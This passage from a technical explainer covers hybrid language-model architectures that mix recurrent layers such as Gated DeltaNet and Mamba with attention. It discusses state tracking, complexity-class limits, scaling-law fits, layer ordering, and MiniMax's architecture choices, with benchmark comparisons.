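Gated DeltaNet without any attention beat the transformer at all seven sizes. It had somewhat more parameters at each size, and its lead at 1 billion is small, but its consistent lead is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for attention. Mamba-2 did worse than the transformer at 1 billion parameters, so the result depends on the kind of recurrence.

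Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention and, like Olmo 3, had trained on about 6 trillion tokens. It scored close to Olmo 3 on multiple-choice questions outside science (74.2 against 78.2) but fell far behind on retrieval from long texts. On RULER, it scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000, while Olmo 3 still scored 67.8 at 64,000 in this comparison. The two models trained on different data, and Falcon-Mamba uses an older recurrent layer, so architecture may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern matches the smaller experiments.

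### Following a series of swaps

Recurrent layers can also do state tracking, which is difficult for attention. It means following how something changes through a series of steps. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. If someone swaps the first and third cups, then the third and fifth, the ball ends up in fifth place. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, the first one doesn't move the ball, and the second moves it to third place. A model therefore has to apply the swaps in the right order to find the ball. State tracking also comes up when a program reassigns its variables, or when a list of chess moves determines the position on the board.

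A recurrent model can store the current arrangement and update it at each swap. An attention layer can read all the swaps at once, but taking a weighted average of them does not apply them in order. A transformer could use one layer for each swap, or repeatedly combine neighboring swaps in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Either way, longer lists need more layers, but a trained transformer has a fixed number.

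This argument only rules out the obvious methods. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can provably solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, whereas tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but this is unproven. If they are right, no such transformer can track arbitrarily long lists of swaps, though it may handle short ones.

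Not every recurrent layer can do it either. Mamba has the same TC⁰ limit as a transformer. The delta rule can perform swaps if its write strength β can go up to 2 instead of 1. Take the key k = (1, −1)/√2. When β = 1, the update multiplies the state by

I − kkᵀ = ½ [[1, 1], [1, 1]],

which replaces both entries with their average, so (7, 3) becomes (5, 5) and the order is lost. When β = 2, it multiplies by

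I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]],

which turns (7, 3) into (3, 7). Merrill and colleagues call this extension "negative eigenvalues", because the update can now reverse the sign of the state along k. Olmo Hybrid includes it, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Their example combines swaps with a lookup. The prompt contains a long list of bits, then five variables that each hold a position in the list, then a series of swaps between the variables. The model must output the bit at the position the first variable holds after the swaps. For example, if the bits are 0 1 1 0, the first variable, a, is 2, and b is 4, then swapping a and b makes a 4, so the answer is the fourth bit, 0.

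A hybrid can use Gated DeltaNet to apply the swaps and then attention to look up the bit. It can also use attention first to fetch the five bits and then Gated DeltaNet to swap them. A transformer alone fails when the series of swaps is long enough, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a recurrent model alone fails when the list has more bits than its state can hold.

Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. With 128 bits and 128 swaps, the hybrid remained essentially perfect, while the transformer and the recurrent model became much less accurate. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

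*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a similar separation without the unproven assumption, for models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. The model reads n bits and then an index j, and must flip the j-th bit if the total number of ones is odd. With the bits 1 0 1 1 and j = 2, there are three ones, so the second bit flips from 0 to 1. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately.

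Steifer also lets the models write intermediate steps before they answer. A pure attention model of modest width then needs a number of steps that grows as some power of the prompt's length. A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, no matter how many steps it writes. Enough intermediate steps can therefore make up for attention's weakness at tracking, but they can't recover a bit that a recurrent model has already lost.

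### Does state tracking explain the saving in tokens?

Merrill and colleagues argue that the ability to express more tasks also explains why hybrids learn faster. They fitted the losses of their smaller models with the formula

L = E + A/N^0.22 + B/D^0.22,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the models differed only in B, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens to reach the same loss. A more flexible fit, which also lets the exponents vary, gives a factor of 1.7 at 7 billion parameters and 1.9 at 70 billion.

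These projections are uncertain. For a training budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's estimated loss is 0.04 nats lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 nats lower to 0.06 nats higher. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found no such advantage on ordinary text, though its models were smaller and half of their layers used full attention.

The proposed explanation treats language modeling as a very large number of small tasks, some common and some rare. A model learns each task after seeing enough examples. If its architecture has no compact way to express a task, the model has to memorize individual cases, which takes more examples. An architecture that can express more tasks would then need fewer tokens overall. This would lower B without changing the exponents, which fits the data.

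Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet learned more efficiently than hybrids with Mamba-2, which can't track swaps, and this supports the explanation. But removing negative eigenvalues hardly affected language modeling, even though it badly damaged state tracking in the artificial tests. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid's loss was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result conflicts with the explanation. Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit, such as more stable training, or the version without negative eigenvalues may still be able to express useful things that a transformer can't.

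### The order of the layers

Cooper and colleagues prove that no single order of attention and recurrent layers in a hybrid is best for every task, assuming that each attention layer can read only a limited window and each recurrent layer has a limited state. For any order of layers, they construct a task that suits it. If another model has no more layers but alternates between the two kinds in the wrong order, it needs an exponentially larger state or a much longer window to do that task. If it has the right alternation but the wrong number of layers of one kind in a row, it needs only a constant factor more.

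A simple example shows why the order of attention and recurrent layers can matter. The prompt gives a list of m items, then the number of one item, then a very long stretch of blanks, and the model has to name that item at the end. If the attention layer comes first, it can look up the item as soon as the number appears, and the recurrent layer then has to carry only that item across the blanks. If the recurrent layer comes first, the attention layer above it can't reach the list from the end of the text, so the recurrent layer has to carry the whole list.

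Cooper and colleagues trained all 16 possible four-layer combinations of attention and Mamba on a similar task, in which the model looks up tokens in successive segments and reports one of them at the end. All 11 combinations with an attention layer somewhere before a Mamba layer scored perfectly in every run. The best runs of the other five scored between 12.5% (all Mamba) and 87.1% (all attention). In eight-layer models tested on associative recall, placing the attention layers first worked better than placing them last.

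The theorem probably matters less for large hybrids whose attention layers cover the whole text, because a late attention layer can still access the list. Merrill and colleagues found that the placement of attention layers had only a small effect on ordinary language modeling. At 1 billion parameters, a hybrid with evenly spaced attention layers had a loss of 0.669 bits per byte, compared with 0.672 when most of them were in the middle.

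### A developer that returned to full attention

The company MiniMax tried a hybrid at full scale and then abandoned it. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined Lightning Attention with full attention, and MiniMax-M1 also used Lightning Attention. The later M2 series has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who headed M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

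According to Sun, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and a long-text benchmark. At larger scale, it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, in which the answer to one lookup determines what to look up next. The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't be sure that these tests would still predict real performance in larger models.

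Other reasons had little to do with recall. Software for linear attention was less mature, and it was unclear how to reuse stored prompts efficiently or combine linear attention with common methods for speeding up generation. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding. Merrill and colleagues had a similar problem with Olmo Hybrid, whose scores dropped sharply under some software settings unless they stored the recurrent state at higher precision. They suspect that small errors build up because the model rewrites its state at every token.

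MiniMax published no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so its size is unknown, but a theoretical result makes the deficit plausible. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a block with one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers needs capacity at least on the order of √n to chain lookups over an input of size n. This limit disappears for chains of k steps if the attention layer can read its cache k times in succession. Real hybrids have many attention layers and can already make several lookups, so the theorem doesn't show that MiniMax's model had to fail.

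MiniMax did publish results for a sliding-window hybrid, which it also considered for M2. The table shows scores after pretraining from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026).

| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
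| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English using material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

At this scale too, reducing attention made no difference on general knowledge and mathematics but considerably hurt performance on long texts. But the team had converted a model that began its training with full attention, and Sun says retrieval heads form early and are hard to move afterward. A model trained with windows from the start might do better. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says its window hybrids matched or surpassed models with full attention in every layer, after the developers added a learned term that lets a head give little or no weight to any token. Sun says the lack of such a term did not cause MiniMax's problem.

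### Designs in current open-weight models

MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention rather than recurrence. In sparse attention, each query reads only selected parts of the earlier text, as in Lu and colleagues' chunk layers. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) lists MiniMax's M3 model, from June 2026, with MiniMax Sparse Attention and a context of a million tokens. VentureBeat describes the change as a response to the cost of full attention. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1 also uses a form of sparse attention that compresses the cache and reuses parts of it across layers.

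Like Kimi K3 and the Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses recurrent layers for most of the model. About 85% of its sequence-mixing layers are Mamba-2, and the rest are softmax attention. The earlier *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) calls keeping a small share of full-attention layers a widely adopted practice. It gives the usual reason, which is that these layers preserve recall over the whole text while the others reduce computation and cache size. The second Kwai report describes replacing dense attention with sparse attention even in those few layers.

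These hybrids can compete with the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares each open-weight model's release date with the date a public proprietary model reached the same score on a combined index. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, compared with 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, two earlier open-weight models without recurrent layers. The models differ in size, data and training, so we can't tell from these figures whether recurrence helped. But K3 evidently came close to the frontier with a fixed state in about three quarters of its sequence-mixing layers and softmax attention in the rest.
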